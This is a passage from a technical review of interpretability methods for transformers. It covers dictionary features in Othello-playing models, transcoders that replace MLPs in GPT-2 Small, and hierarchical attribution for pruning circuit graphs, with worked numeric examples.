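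The explanation is plausible, but a single score is not enough to show why the head prefers the opponent's moves to the player's own. Decomposing the score for one of the player's own nearby moves could test the explanation by showing whether the colour terms become smaller or negative.

### Detecting a flipped piece

L1M379 represented c-3 as White's at move 8, so the model must have detected the flip no later than the layer 1 MLP. ADC identified three main contributors, all from the layer 0 attention dictionary. They correspond to the pieces played at moves 6, 7 and 8, the three pieces that determine the flip. He and colleagues concluded that layer 0 attention retrieves these pieces and adds information about whether each is the player's own, and that the MLP then performs an "and" operation on the result.

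The choice of contributors is convincing, since nothing in the method favours pieces that lie on one line. The evidence for "and" is weaker. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2)$ activates only when all three inputs are 1, while one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-0.5)$ activates when any of them is. When all three inputs are 1, ADC gives each a contribution of 1 for both neurons. Telling the neurons apart requires knowing the bias or what happens when an input is removed. He and colleagues reported neither for this circuit, so the case for "and" rests largely on the rules of Othello, under which two of the three pieces would not be enough.

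The same trace showed an early example of attention superposition, the idea that a model can spread one attention feature over several heads, much as it spreads ordinary features over several neurons. Heads 6 and 7 in layer 0 both contributed to L0A629, one of the three features, while only head 7 contributed to the other two. He and colleagues took this as a case of attention superposition "in the wild". One feature on one input is weak evidence, because two heads with separate functions could also happen to write in similar directions. More support came in 2025, when Anthropic researchers reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The idea also motivated Lorsa, the OpenMOSS team's later sparse replacement for attention layers.

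### The quality of the dictionaries

The most serious weakness of the work is the quality of its dictionary features, because the circuits are built from them. In each dictionary, He and colleagues found that about 75% of the 1,024 features were dead, meaning they never activated in 50,000 inputs. That leaves roughly 256 live features per dictionary. On a typical token, between 60 and 100 of these were active, depending on the dictionary, and in the late MLP layers the number was close to 128, the width of the model. For comparison, the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues typically had 10 to 20 active features for a layer of 512 neurons.

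An average live feature was therefore active on roughly a quarter to two fifths of all tokens. At this density, the dictionaries' near-perfect reconstruction is not evidence that their features are meaningful, as it would be if few were active. Almost any 128 directions, even random ones, can exactly reconstruct a 128-dimensional vector if the coefficients can take either sign. He and colleagues suspected that they had set the sparsity penalty too low.

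They also argued, reasonably, that Othello is denser than language. Each of the 64 squares is always the player's own, the opponent's or empty, so a dictionary with one feature for each possibility would have 64 active features at every move. An L0 of 60 is therefore not absurd for a model that tracks the whole board. But each feature in such a dictionary would describe one square, whereas L2A474 describes six and has many near-duplicates among its contributors.

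Anthropic's March 2024 comments focused on this density. In the company's experience, dictionaries with so many active features tend to be polysemantic at lower activations. This matters because He and colleagues interpreted each feature from its 2,048 strongest activations. For a feature active on a quarter of 1.2 million positions, that is less than 1% of about 300,000 activations. The labels may be accurate for those positions and wrong for most of the rest. The risk is greatest for the weaker contributors in a circuit, since a feature that is only mildly active in a given game may not have its usual meaning there.

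Anthropic asked for measurements of the interpretations' specificity (how often the supposed concept is present when a feature activates) and sensitivity (how often the feature activates when the concept is present). It also asked for follow-up work with sparser dictionaries, which might make the circuits clearer and better at predicting the effects of ablation. Anthropic was also interested in using this kind of analysis to identify the shortcuts that let Othello models avoid playing through the game move by move.

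Another limitation is that each detailed circuit describes only particular inputs. He and colleagues did not claim a universal understanding of Othello-GPT, and said they had chosen representative cases with clean structures. The examples therefore show that the method can find sensible circuits, but not how often it does.

### Tracing a smaller board from the weights

An independent researcher later avoided the dependence on single games by tracing a 6×6 Othello model from its weights alone. The model had three layers and about 600,000 parameters, and its dictionaries included SAEs for attention and transcoders for the MLPs. The strength of a connection into a transcoder feature was the dot product of that feature's encoder direction and the earlier feature's decoder direction, which requires no activations and is the same for every game.

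The resulting graph for the corner square A1 was easy to read. One feature represented A1 as empty, A2 as the opponent's and A3 as the player's own, which makes A1 a legal move. Another represented the same pattern along the other edge, A1-B1-C1. Both fed into a later feature that acted like an "or" gate and was active whenever A1 was legal. The graph shows both inputs because the calculation doesn't depend on which one is active in a particular game.

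A strong connection in the graph may never matter in practice, because two features can have closely aligned directions and yet never be active together. The work addresses the complaint about single inputs, but it does not answer Anthropic's question about ablations because the researcher did not test the circuits with patching.

### Zhang's sparser dictionaries

Zhang (2026) addressed the density and the labels more directly in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis at UCLA. The model again had six layers and a width of 128, but played on a 6×6 board. Zhang trained it on random games, and 99.62% of its top $k$ predictions were legal, where $k$ is the number of legal moves in the position. Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP and an SAE for the residual stream after each layer, with 8,192 features in each dictionary. The transcoders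 and SAEs used JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

These dictionaries were much sparser in most of the model. In layers 0 to 4, the transcoders averaged 10 to 30 active features and the SAEs averaged 23 to 45. Inserting any one dictionary into the model changed its accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points. The smaller board explains some of the difference from He and colleagues' results, but probably not all of it, so much of the density in the 2024 dictionaries was likely avoidable. In the last layer, however, the transcoder had 228 active features and the SAE had 256, both well above the model's width.

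To measure how interpretable the features were, Zhang fitted a decision tree to each one, using about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as "square 8 holds an opponent's piece". Zhang scored each fit by F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is active when the tree predicts it) with recall (how many of its activations the tree predicts). This is close to the test of specificity and sensitivity that Anthropic had asked for. In layer 0, 58.1% of the transcoder features that Zhang analysed scored above 0.99, but by layer 5 only 1.8% did. For the SAEs, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%.

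The high scores in early layers may be somewhat inflated, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive examples. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of positions, and a tree catches 99% of its activations but also gives a false alarm on 1% of the other positions. On a balanced sample, the tree's F1 is 0.99. At the feature's natural frequency, half of the tree's positive predictions would be false alarms, and its F1 would be about 0.66.

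The low scores in the last layer may partly reflect the choice of facts. Zhang included the number and spatial distribution of legal moves, but the thesis does not list the legality of each square. Yet He and colleagues reported finding legal-move features in layer 5. Without the legality of each square as an input, a tree has to work it out from pieces in up to eight directions. Zhang identified missing facts as the main obstacle. Even with a more powerful classifier, 13% of the transcoder features and 20% of the SAE features scored poorly.

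The remaining uninterpretable features don't necessarily reflect the model itself. Zhang argued that they do, since the dictionaries preserved the model's accuracy so well. But Zhang trained the dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions, not to match its activations, so a dictionary could reach the right moves by a somewhat different computation. Zhang also found that changing the sparsity penalty had almost no effect because of how the optimiser scaled the gradients, so a different training method might make the last layer sparser.

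The thesis also includes six interventions on features, all in one game. In the clearest one, Zhang swapped the activations of two layer-0 features, one for "the move is 32" and one for "the move is 18". The probability of moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, while the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. The model evidently uses these features to represent the current move.

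Board-state features gave a less complete result. Zhang zeroed nine layer-4 features related to an opponent's piece on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that piece rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, but the probability of the moves that required the piece fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the model still largely behaved as if the piece were there. Similar interventions in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, which Zhang attributed either to other features carrying the same information or to later layers recomputing it.

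Zhang did not trace any circuits, arguing that tracing requires interpretable features at every depth and that the last layer has too few. That requirement may be too strict, since a trace can start from a feature in the middle of the model, as He and colleagues' did. The sparser dictionaries in layers 0 to 4 would be enough to retrace the flip circuit. Removing the circuit's three inputs one at a time would then show whether the MLP computes an "and".

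## Replacing the MLP with a skip dictionary in GPT-2 Small

ADC traced features through an MLP's neurons by holding every neuron's gate fixed. In May 2024, Ge and colleagues trained a sparse dictionary for each of the 12 MLPs in GPT-2 Small to predict the MLP's output from its input, then traced features through the dictionary instead of the neurons. They called this dictionary a skip SAE in the first version of their paper and a transcoder, now the usual name, in the July revision.

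### The training objective

For an MLP input $\mathbf{x}$, a transcoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\,\mathbf{f},$$

and training minimises the average of

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1 .$$

Replacing $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})$ with $\mathbf{x}$ turns this into the objective of an SAE on the MLP's input. Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of $W_E$), which determines what the feature detects in the input, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_D$), which determines what it adds to the output. An SAE on the MLP's output also finds features of that output, but it does not show how the layer computed them.

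Ge and colleagues left out the decoder bias to keep the circuits simple. This removes one of the constants that received most of the attribution for feature L4M319 in Othello-GPT, but the encoder biases remain.

A transcoder is an MLP with one hidden layer. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, while each transcoder has 24,576 features. So the method replaces a narrow MLP, whose hidden units are hard to interpret, with a wide one whose hidden units are rarely active and often have a clear meaning.

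### Why the transcoder's ReLU is less of a problem

Each transcoder feature has its own ReLU, so a transcoder is no more linear than the MLP it replaces. The May version addresses this with a thought experiment. If we delete every feature that is inactive on a given input, the output stays the same because those features contributed zero. The remaining computation is linear because a ReLU passes positive values through unchanged.

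But this argument applies equally well to an MLP with ReLU neurons, as Ge and colleagues acknowledged. ADC does exactly this when it deletes the inactive neurons. They replied that a transcoder's hidden units are interpretable, while an MLP's neurons generally are not.

The July version relies on a stronger point, which is that the connections between transcoder features are the same on every input. Under ADC, one unit of an upstream feature $k$ contributes to an MLP feature $Y$ by

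$$\mathbf{w}_Y W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})\big)\,W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{d}_k ,$$

which depends on $\mathbf{x}$ through the gates. Suppose $k$ reaches $Y$ through two ReLU neurons, one of which passes on $+1.5$ when its gate is open and the other $-0.5$. The connection then has a strength of 1 if both gates are open, 1.5 or $-0.5$ if only one is, and 0 if neither is. A connection measured on one input may have the opposite sign on the next. With a transcoder, the same quantity is

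$$\mathbf{e}_Y\cdot\mathbf{d}_k ,$$

the dot product of $Y$'s encoder direction and $k$'s decoder direction. No neurons lie between the two features, so there are no gates in the formula.

Here is a made-up two-dimensional example without LayerNorm. Features A and B of an early transcoder have decoder directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$. Feature $Y$ of a later transcoder has encoder direction $(2, -1)$ and bias $-1$. The edge from A to $Y$ has weight $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$, and the edge from B to $Y$ has weight $-1$.

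| Input | A active at | B active at | From A | From B | Bias | Pre-activation of $Y$ | Activation of $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The weights are the same in both rows, and only the activations change. On the second input, $Y$ is inactive and drops out of the graph.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why fixed weights are useful. Patching on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but it can't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same. ADC can't either, whereas with transcoders one can look up the weight of the edge from the English-surname feature to the later one. As in the graph of the 6×6 Othello model, though, a large weight doesn't guarantee that the edge matters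 in practice.

Fixed weights would also help with the flip circuit in Othello-GPT, where the trace could not show whether the MLP computed an "and" or an "or" of three inputs. If a single transcoder feature detected the flip, its encoder bias and three incoming weights would show how many of the inputs must be active to activate it.

Edges that pass through attention are only partly fixed. The product of the encoder direction, the OV matrix and the decoder direction is the same on every input, but the head multiplies it by an attention weight that changes with the text.

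### What "strictly linear" means

Ge and colleagues describe the resulting graph as strictly linear. Each node is an active feature, and the activation of node $u$ is a weighted sum of the activations of the nodes that feed into it:

$$a_u = \sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\,a_v .$$

This is correct for a single input if the set of active features, the attention patterns and the normalisation scale are all held fixed. Ge and colleagues rescaled each dictionary's input to a length of $\sqrt{768}$, where 768 is the width of the residual stream. LayerNorm does much the same before it applies its learned weights. The scale divides all contributions to a feature from its own token position equally, so it changes their size but not their ranking on one input.

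The formula also has no constant term. In the example above, A and B together contribute 4 to $Y$ on the first input, but $Y$'s activation is 3 because of its bias. The formula holds only if one adds the biases to the graph as extra inputs. The May version lists the graph's starting points as the features of the word embedding, the position embedding and the dictionaries' reconstruction errors, but leaves out the biases.

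The transcoders' errors are a more serious qualification. Each error, $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\hat{\mathbf{y}}$, depends on $\mathbf{x}$ in a complicated, nonlinear way, but the graph treats it as an input that nothing else influences. Tracing therefore stops at the error nodes, which contain whatever part of the MLP's computation the transcoders failed to learn. Ge and colleagues say that they avoid the linear approximation of earlier methods. This is true of the attribution step, but the transcoder is itself a trained approximation of the MLP. One advantage of approximating in the dictionary rather than in the attribution is that the size of the error is easy to measure.

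As under ADC, a feature's contribution does not predict the effect of removing it. In the example, removing A from the first input would lower $Y$'s activation by 3, although A contributes 5.

The problem of silenced neurons also remains for features. On the second input, $Y$ would have an activation of 1 if B were absent. If $Y$ lowers the logit of some token, B raises that logit by keeping $Y$ inactive. The graph omits this effect because it does not include $Y$. The transcoder makes the effect easier to check, since one can still split $Y$'s pre-activation of $-2$ into $2$, $-3$ and $-1$ and see that B keeps $Y$ inactive. However, one first has to identify $Y$ as a candidate among more than 24,000 inactive features in its layer.

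In an appendix, Ge and colleagues qualify the phrase "strictly linear". They treat attention, normalisation and ReLU as functions of the form $W(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$, and compute contributions by holding $W(\mathbf{x})$ constant. They write that this is trivial unless one also explains where $W(\mathbf{x})$ comes from or shows that its variation is unimportant. They partly explain it for attention by splitting the scores into pairs of features, as He and colleagues had done. They don't explain the normalisation scale, and Baroni and colleagues' measurements of GPT-2 Small suggest that its variation matters.

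### Where the idea came from

The idea predates the two 2024 papers that made it well known. In late 2023, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* described an experimental option called "MLP stretchers", which Marks and Mueller credited to a suggestion by Max Li. The reasoning was that a model's features might correspond to the neurons of a much larger model, so one could look for them by training a wider, sparse version of the MLP. The resulting dictionaries seemed decent, but Marks and Mueller did not pursue them.

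In January 2024, Anthropic reported experiments under the heading "Predicting Future Activations". One variant predicted the MLP's output from the residual stream before the MLP, as a transcoder does. The features were interpretable, but the team could not yet say whether they were better or worse than those of an ordinary SAE. The team already recognized the main benefit for circuits, which is that the input and output weights connect directly to the residual stream, so the linear analysis of Elhage and colleagues can include MLPs.

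Ge and colleagues' paper followed in May. It presents skip SAEs as a new method and cites neither of these precedents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky and colleagues, appeared on 17 June and cites both. Dunefsky and colleagues had begun the work that winter and described it in an online post in the spring, so the dates of the two papers don't settle who first traced circuits this way. The May version of Ge and colleagues' paper and the conference version of Dunefsky and colleagues' paper don't cite each other, and the two groups may well have arrived at the method separately.

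Interpretability researchers were using the word "transcoder" informally by then, and its origin is unclear. Ge and colleagues had adopted it by the time they presented their paper at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine learning conference.

The older name is easy to confuse with the skip transcoder, a later design that adds a linear path from input to output:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\,\mathbf{f} + W_S\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}.$$

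The "skip" in "skip SAE" refers to predicting across the MLP, while in "skip transcoder" it refers to the extra term $W_S\,\mathbf{x}$, which bypasses the features. The dictionaries of Ge and colleagues don't have this term.

### Training the GPT-2 dictionaries

Ge and colleagues trained 12 transcoders, 12 SAEs on the attention outputs and 24 SAEs on the residual stream. Each dictionary had 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the model, and was trained on 1 billion tokens of web text. Training took 20 hours per dictionary on an A100 GPU, or 960 hours for all 48. To avoid the dead features that had been so common in the Othello dictionaries, they added a loss term, introduced by Anthropic in January, that pushes inactive features towards the part of the target that the active ones fail to reconstruct.

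After training they pruned each dictionary, removing any feature that met one of three conditions:

- Its decoder direction had a length below 0.99. Training caps the length at 1, and the L1 penalty favours long directions because they allow smaller activations, so a useful feature should reach the cap.
- Its highest activation was below 1. Such features contributed little and tended to activate in unrelated contexts.
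- It was active on fewer than one token in a million, or about 1,000 times in the training data. Ge and colleagues considered these features too closely tied to particular tokens in particular contexts.

The last condition depends on what one wants to explain. If a rare feature matters on some prompt, pruning it moves its effect into the error node.

The final step corrected for the L1 penalty, which shrinks activations. Ge and colleagues froze the encoder, so that the same features stayed active, and retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for the features using only the reconstruction error.

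### How well the transcoders imitate the MLPs

In the May version, the skip SAEs had both better reconstruction and better sparsity than SAEs trained on the MLP outputs in 8 of the 12 layers. Ge and colleagues called this surprising. One would expect a transcoder to do worse, since it has to compute the MLP's output as well as split it into features. A possible explanation is that features which overlap in the MLP's output are easier to tell apart in its input.

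Dunefsky and colleagues found much the same in one layer each of GPT-2 Small and two open research models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. At a given sparsity, replacing the MLP with a transcoder raised the model's loss no more than using an SAE did, and the transcoder's advantage seemed to grow with model size. They tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

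They also examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the MLP's input, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features responded to a single token regardless of context. The samples are small, but transcoder features don't appear to be any harder to interpret than SAE features.

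Ge and colleagues reported the following results for their transcoders:

| Layer | Active features per token | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 94.2% | 99.7% | 3.192 |
| 1 | 49 | 82.0% | 86.4% | 3.182 |
| 2 | 51 | 86.3% | 81.2% | 3.185 |
| 3 | 57 | 76.6% | 83.4% | 3.187 |
| 4 | 76 | 73.4% | 80.1% | 3.189 |
| 5 | 84 | 73.5% | 84.2% | 3.188 |
| 6 | 90 | 72.8% | 82.9% | 3.191 |
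| 7 | 86 | 73.2% | 81.9% | 3.191 |
| 8 | 87 | 74.1% | 83.3% | 3.191 |
| 9 | 90 | 75.9% | 81.9% | 3.193 |
| 10 | 95 | 79.7% | 81.6% | 3.199 |
| 11 | 79 | 80.3% | 77.3% | 3.217 |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the MLP's output that the transcoder reproduces. The last column is the model's average loss in predicting the next token when the transcoder's output replaces that of the MLP. Loss recovered compares this with what happens when one ablates the MLP:

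$$R = \frac{L_{\text{without}}-L_{\text{transcoder}}}{L_{\text{without}}-L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where the three losses are those of the model without the MLP, with the transcoder in its place, and intact.

The score is 1 if the transcoder does as well as the original MLP, and 0 if it does no better than ablation.

The features are far sparser than in Othello-GPT. On an average token, at most 95 are active in a space of 768 dimensions, whereas the late Othello dictionaries had nearly as many active features as dimensions. Good reconstruction is therefore more meaningful here, but it is also much less complete. In layers 4 to 8, the transcoders miss more than a quarter of the variance.

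The loss-recovered scores are hard to compare between layers because they depend on how much ablation raises the loss. Layer 0 scores 99.7% and layer 1 only 86.4%, yet the model's loss is higher with the layer 0 transcoder. Ablating layer 0 must raise the loss so much that even a noticeable error is small by comparison. The 12 losses with transcoders are within 0.04 of one another.

The graph also runs through the attention dictionaries, so they matter just as much. They explain between 69% (layer 3) and 92% (layer 0) of the variance, with 23 to 127 features active per token.

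All these scores are for one dictionary at a time, with the rest of the model intact. Ge and colleagues do not report the model's loss with all 12 transcoders inserted together, with or without the attention dictionaries. The combined effect can be much larger than the individual scores suggest. Replacing all 12 MLPs at once with a different set of GPT-2 Small transcoders raised the loss from 3.59 to 4.23, which roughly halved the probability the model gave the correct next token (on a geometric average).

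That figure doesn't apply directly to the graphs, because a graph that includes the error nodes adds each error back. Later layers then receive the same input as in the original model, so the errors don't compound during the run. But each layer's error still reduces the share of a logit that the graph can explain. If a logit depended on a chain of features in four layers, and error nodes supplied 20% of the activation at each step, only $0.8^4$, or about 41%, of the logit would trace back to the input tokens.

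The graphs are also very large. All the transcoders and attention dictionaries together average about 1,850 active features per token, so the 15-token sentence about John and Mary produces a graph with nearly 28,000 nodes.

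## Hierarchical attribution: pruning the graph during the backward pass

A graph of nearly 28,000 nodes is too large to read, so Ge and colleagues needed to find the small part of it that accounts for a given output. For small graphs, they inspected the direct contributions by hand. For larger ones, they developed hierarchical attribution, which works backwards from the output, as backpropagation does, and calculates how much each node contributes to that output. It removes low-scoring nodes along the way, so the scores of earlier nodes exclude paths through the removed ones.

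### The graph and the attribution score

The graph is the linear one from the previous section, with activations $a_v$ and edge weights $k_{v,u}$. It has one target node $t$, which is usually a logit but can also be a feature. All edges run forwards through the model, so the graph has no cycles.

The graph's leaves are the nodes with no incoming edges. Ge and colleagues call the embedding leaves interpretable and the error nodes uninterpretable, and they delete all the error nodes before pruning anything else. Nothing feeds into an error node, so deleting it leaves the other nodes' scores unchanged. But deleting the error nodes also removes their contribution to the target, so the graph can fall well short of the full logit even before any features are pruned.

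The attribution score of a node is its activation times the gradient of the target with respect to that activation:

$$\mathrm{attr}_{v,t} = a_v\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}.$$

The gradient is the sum, over all routes from $v$ to $t$, of the product of the edge weights along each route. If the only route is a single edge, the score equals the direct contribution. Attribution patching uses the same kind of product as an approximation, because gradients in the original model change with the activations. In the linear graph, the gradient is constant as long as the quantities the graph treats as fixed do not change.

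### The algorithm

The method needs one forward run, to record the activations, and one backward pass. The backward pass visits the nodes in an order that puts each node after all the nodes it feeds into:

1. Set the target's gradient $g_t$ to 1.
2. At each other node $v$, compute the gradient from the nodes it feeds into, $g_v = \sum_{u} k_{v,u}\, g_u$.
3. Multiply by the activation to get the score, $g_v a_v$.
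4. If the score is below a threshold $\tau$, drop the node and set $g_v$ to 0. Otherwise keep both.
5. Stop after the last leaf. The remaining nodes and the edges between them form the circuit.

Without step 4, this is ordinary backpropagation. Earlier nodes compute their gradients from those of later nodes, so setting a dropped node's gradient to zero stops credit from reaching earlier nodes through it. Ordinary pruning finishes the backward pass before dropping every node whose score is below the threshold.

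Ge and colleagues write that most prior work pruned the graph after attribution, and cite sparse feature circuits and ACDC. Sparse feature circuits fits this description, since according to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, it estimates the effect of every feature and then keeps those above a threshold. ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, does not fit, because it prunes as it goes. Like hierarchical attribution, it works from the output back to the input, permanently removing each edge whose removal barely changes the output. Hierarchical attribution replaces ACDC's patching with gradients, so it scores the whole graph in one backward pass instead of rerunning the model for every edge it tests.

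Because hierarchical attribution uses gradients, it also gives the same circuit for any valid processing order. A node's score depends only on later nodes, which have already been kept or pruned. ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests a node's incoming edges, and in one case it did.

### A worked example

Take three leaves with activations $e_1 = 2$, $e_2 = 1$ and $e_3 = 1$. They feed four intermediate features,

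$$m_1 = 1.5\,e_1, \qquad m_2 = m_3 = 0.4\,e_2, \qquad n = e_3,$$

and the target is

$$t = m_1 + m_2 + m_3 - n = 3 + 0.4 + 0.4 - 1 = 2.8.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the two ways of pruning give these results:

| Node | Activation | Score, ordinary | Kept? | Score, hierarchical | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | 3 | 3 | yes | 3 | yes |
| $m_2$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 | no |
| $m_3$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 | no |
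| $n$ | 1 | −1 | no | −1 | no |
| $e_1$ | 2 | 3 | yes | 3 | yes |
| $e_2$ | 1 | 0.8 | yes | 0 | no |
| $e_3$ | 1 | −1 | no | 0 | no |

Ordinary pruning drops $m_2$ and $m_3$ but keeps $e_2$, whose score of 0.8 came through them, so $e_2$ stays in the circuit with no route to the target. Hierarchical attribution sets the gradients of $m_2$ and $m_3$ to zero before it reaches $e_2$, so it drops $e_2$ too and keeps only $e_1$ and $m_1$.

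Pruning made the circuit smaller but also removed the leaf $e_2$, which supplied 0.8 of the target, more than the threshold. The method dropped it only because its effect was split between two weak nodes. The more evenly a model spreads a computation over similar features, the more of it the method will miss. This is plausible in practice, since He and colleagues had found many near-duplicate features contributing to a single feature in Othello-GPT.

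The circuit also omits all suppressive features. Feature activations are never negative, so a feature's score is negative whenever its gradient is. Because the threshold must be positive, the method drops every feature that lowers the target on balance, however strong its effect. Here it drops $n$, although $n$ matters more than $m_2$ and $m_3$ together. The only remaining leaf has a score of 3.0, so the circuit appears to explain 107% of the target.

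That figure looks almost perfect because the method left out two contributions that nearly cancel, $+0.8$ from $e_2$ and $-1$ from $e_3$. If the threshold applied to the absolute value of the score, the circuit would also include $n$ and $e_3$, but despite being more complete, its leaves would sum to 2.0, or 71% of the target.

Dropping suppressors can also inflate the scores of other nodes. Suppose a feature adds 0.8 to the target through one node and subtracts 0.6 through another, which has a negative score overall. The feature's true total is 0.2, below the threshold. Once the method drops the suppressing node, the feature's score rises to 0.8 and it enters the circuit.

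In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced transcoder features in FLUX.1, an image generator. They avoided the sign problem by applying their threshold to absolute values, so suppressors can stay in the graph.

### Why the leaf scores add up

Ge and colleagues evaluate a circuit by adding the scores of its leaves. This relies on a theorem that in a linear computation graph, the activation of the target equals the sum of the leaves' attribution scores:

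$$a_t = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{leaves}} \mathrm{attr}_{v,t}.$$

The proof divides the target's activation among earlier and earlier nodes without changing the total. At the start, the target holds all the credit, $g_t a_t = a_t$. If a node $u$ is not a leaf, its activation is $a_u = \sum_v k_{v,u}\, a_v$, so its credit is

$$g_u a_u = \sum_v g_u\, k_{v,u}\, a_v .$$

One can therefore redistribute the credit at $u$ by giving each incoming node $v$ the amount $g_u k_{v,u} a_v$. By the time the backward pass reaches $v$, it has received credit from every node it feeds into, and these amounts add up to its attribution score, $g_v a_v$. Each step preserves the total credit, and at the end only the leaves hold any. In the example, 2.8 becomes $3 + 0.4 + 0.4 - 1$ and then $3 + 0.8 - 1$.

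The same argument shows what pruning does to the total. When the algorithm drops a node, the credit that the node held at that moment leaves the account and goes no further back. So

$$a_t = (\text{scores of the kept leaves}) + (\text{scores of the nodes at which credit was dropped}),$$

or $2.8 = 3.0 + (0.4 + 0.4 - 1)$ in the example. The missing part costs nothing to compute, and listing its positive and negative terms separately would reveal the cancellation that the figure of 107% hides. Mazur and colleagues do something similar for the features that their search never gets round to expanding. They fold the credit of these features into extra nodes labelled as truncation error, which nearly preserves the sum.

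Pruning also makes it less clear what counts as a leaf. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to the target and gets its activation from ten word-embedding features that supply 0.3 each. A threshold of 0.5 removes all ten inputs but keeps the feature. Because the feature then has no incoming edges, it is a leaf under the literal definition, and the circuit recovers all 3 without tracing any of it to the text. If only the original leaves count, the circuit recovers none of the 3. The theorem is most informative under this stricter reading, since an end-to-end circuit is meant to connect the output to the input.

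### Biases and gates

The theorem, like the formula for activations it rests on, holds only if the encoder biases count as inputs to the graph. Suppose $m_1$ in the example were $2e_1 - 1$, which is still 3. Then $e_1$ would have a score of 4, and the scores of the three leaves would sum to $4 + 0.8 - 1 = 3.8$ instead of 2.8. Adding the bias as a fourth leaf with a score of $-1$ restores the correct total.

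Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had already proved the exact condition for ReLU networks. Without biases, the output of such a network equals the input times the gradient, summed over the inputs. With biases, one must add each bias times its own gradient:

$$f(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{b}) = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f \cdot \mathbf{x} + \nabla_{\mathbf{b}} f \cdot \mathbf{b}.$$

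Unlike in linear regression, the bias terms do not combine into a single constant for the whole model, because their gradients depend on which units are active. Sometimes the bias terms receive all the attribution, as in the "or" gate that ADC could not explain.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a bias contributes its own value, but their proof leaves biases out. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* treats constant bias vectors as leaves alongside the token embeddings. Mazur and colleagues collect all the bias terms for a target into one number and state that the edges sum to the target's pre-activation minus that number. Either approach fixes the theorem, but biases treated as leaves need to be exempt from the signed threshold, which would otherwise delete every bias that lowers the target.

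A more basic limitation is that all the gates stay as they were in the full run. Take a feature

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y_1 + y_2 - 1.2)$$

with $x = 1$ and $y_1 = y_2 = 0.4$, so that $u = 0.6$, and let $u$ add its activation directly to the target. With a threshold of 0.5, pruning keeps $u$ and $x$ and drops $y_1$ and $y_2$. The kept input and the bias then sum to $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$. Yet if one ran the circuit with $y_1$ and $y_2$ set to zero, $u$ would be inactive and contribute exactly 0.

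The leaf sum therefore measures contributions in the original run and does not predict what the pruned circuit would compute on its own. Ge and colleagues present it as a way to measure a circuit's causal effect without intervening, and so without triggering self-repair, but it can't show that the circuit is sufficient to produce the output.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from this gap in *DeltaTrace*, noting that derivatives from the original run generally cannot reproduce the change in output from masking part of the input. Their method runs the model twice, once normally and once with the chosen tokens masked, and replaces each derivative with the average slope between the two runs. If masking sets $y_1$ and $y_2$ to zero, the input to $u$'s ReLU falls from 0.6 to $-0.2$, and its output falls from 0.6 to 0. The average slope is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, so $y_1$ and $y_2$ get 0.3 each,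 which add up to the actual drop of 0.6. The ordinary gradient would give them 0.4 each, overstating the drop by 0.2.

Liang and colleagues use the same conservation argument as the leaf-sum theorem, but their total is a measured difference between two runs, so someone has to choose what replaces the masked tokens. Their method assigns credit to input words and does not build a circuit of features.

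### The test on 20 sentences

Ge and colleagues compared hierarchical attribution with ordinary pruning on 20 sentences of the John-and-Mary type. At each of 30 thresholds, they measured how much of the logit each circuit recovered and how many nodes remained. For a given number of nodes, hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the logit.

Comparing circuits of equal size is sensible because the same threshold can leave very different numbers of nodes under the two methods. But the test covers only one task in one model, and it applies all 30 thresholds to the same 20 sentences.

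Some of hierarchical attribution's advantage is also nearly automatic, because ordinary pruning keeps nodes like $e_2$, which enlarge the circuit but cannot affect the target. A simpler way to remove them is to keep only nodes with a route to the target, which in the worked example would give the same circuit as hierarchical attribution. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces language model failures on realistic benchmarks, takes a similar step. It prunes by magnitude and then extracts a connected subgraph, since pruning can leave the graph in pieces.

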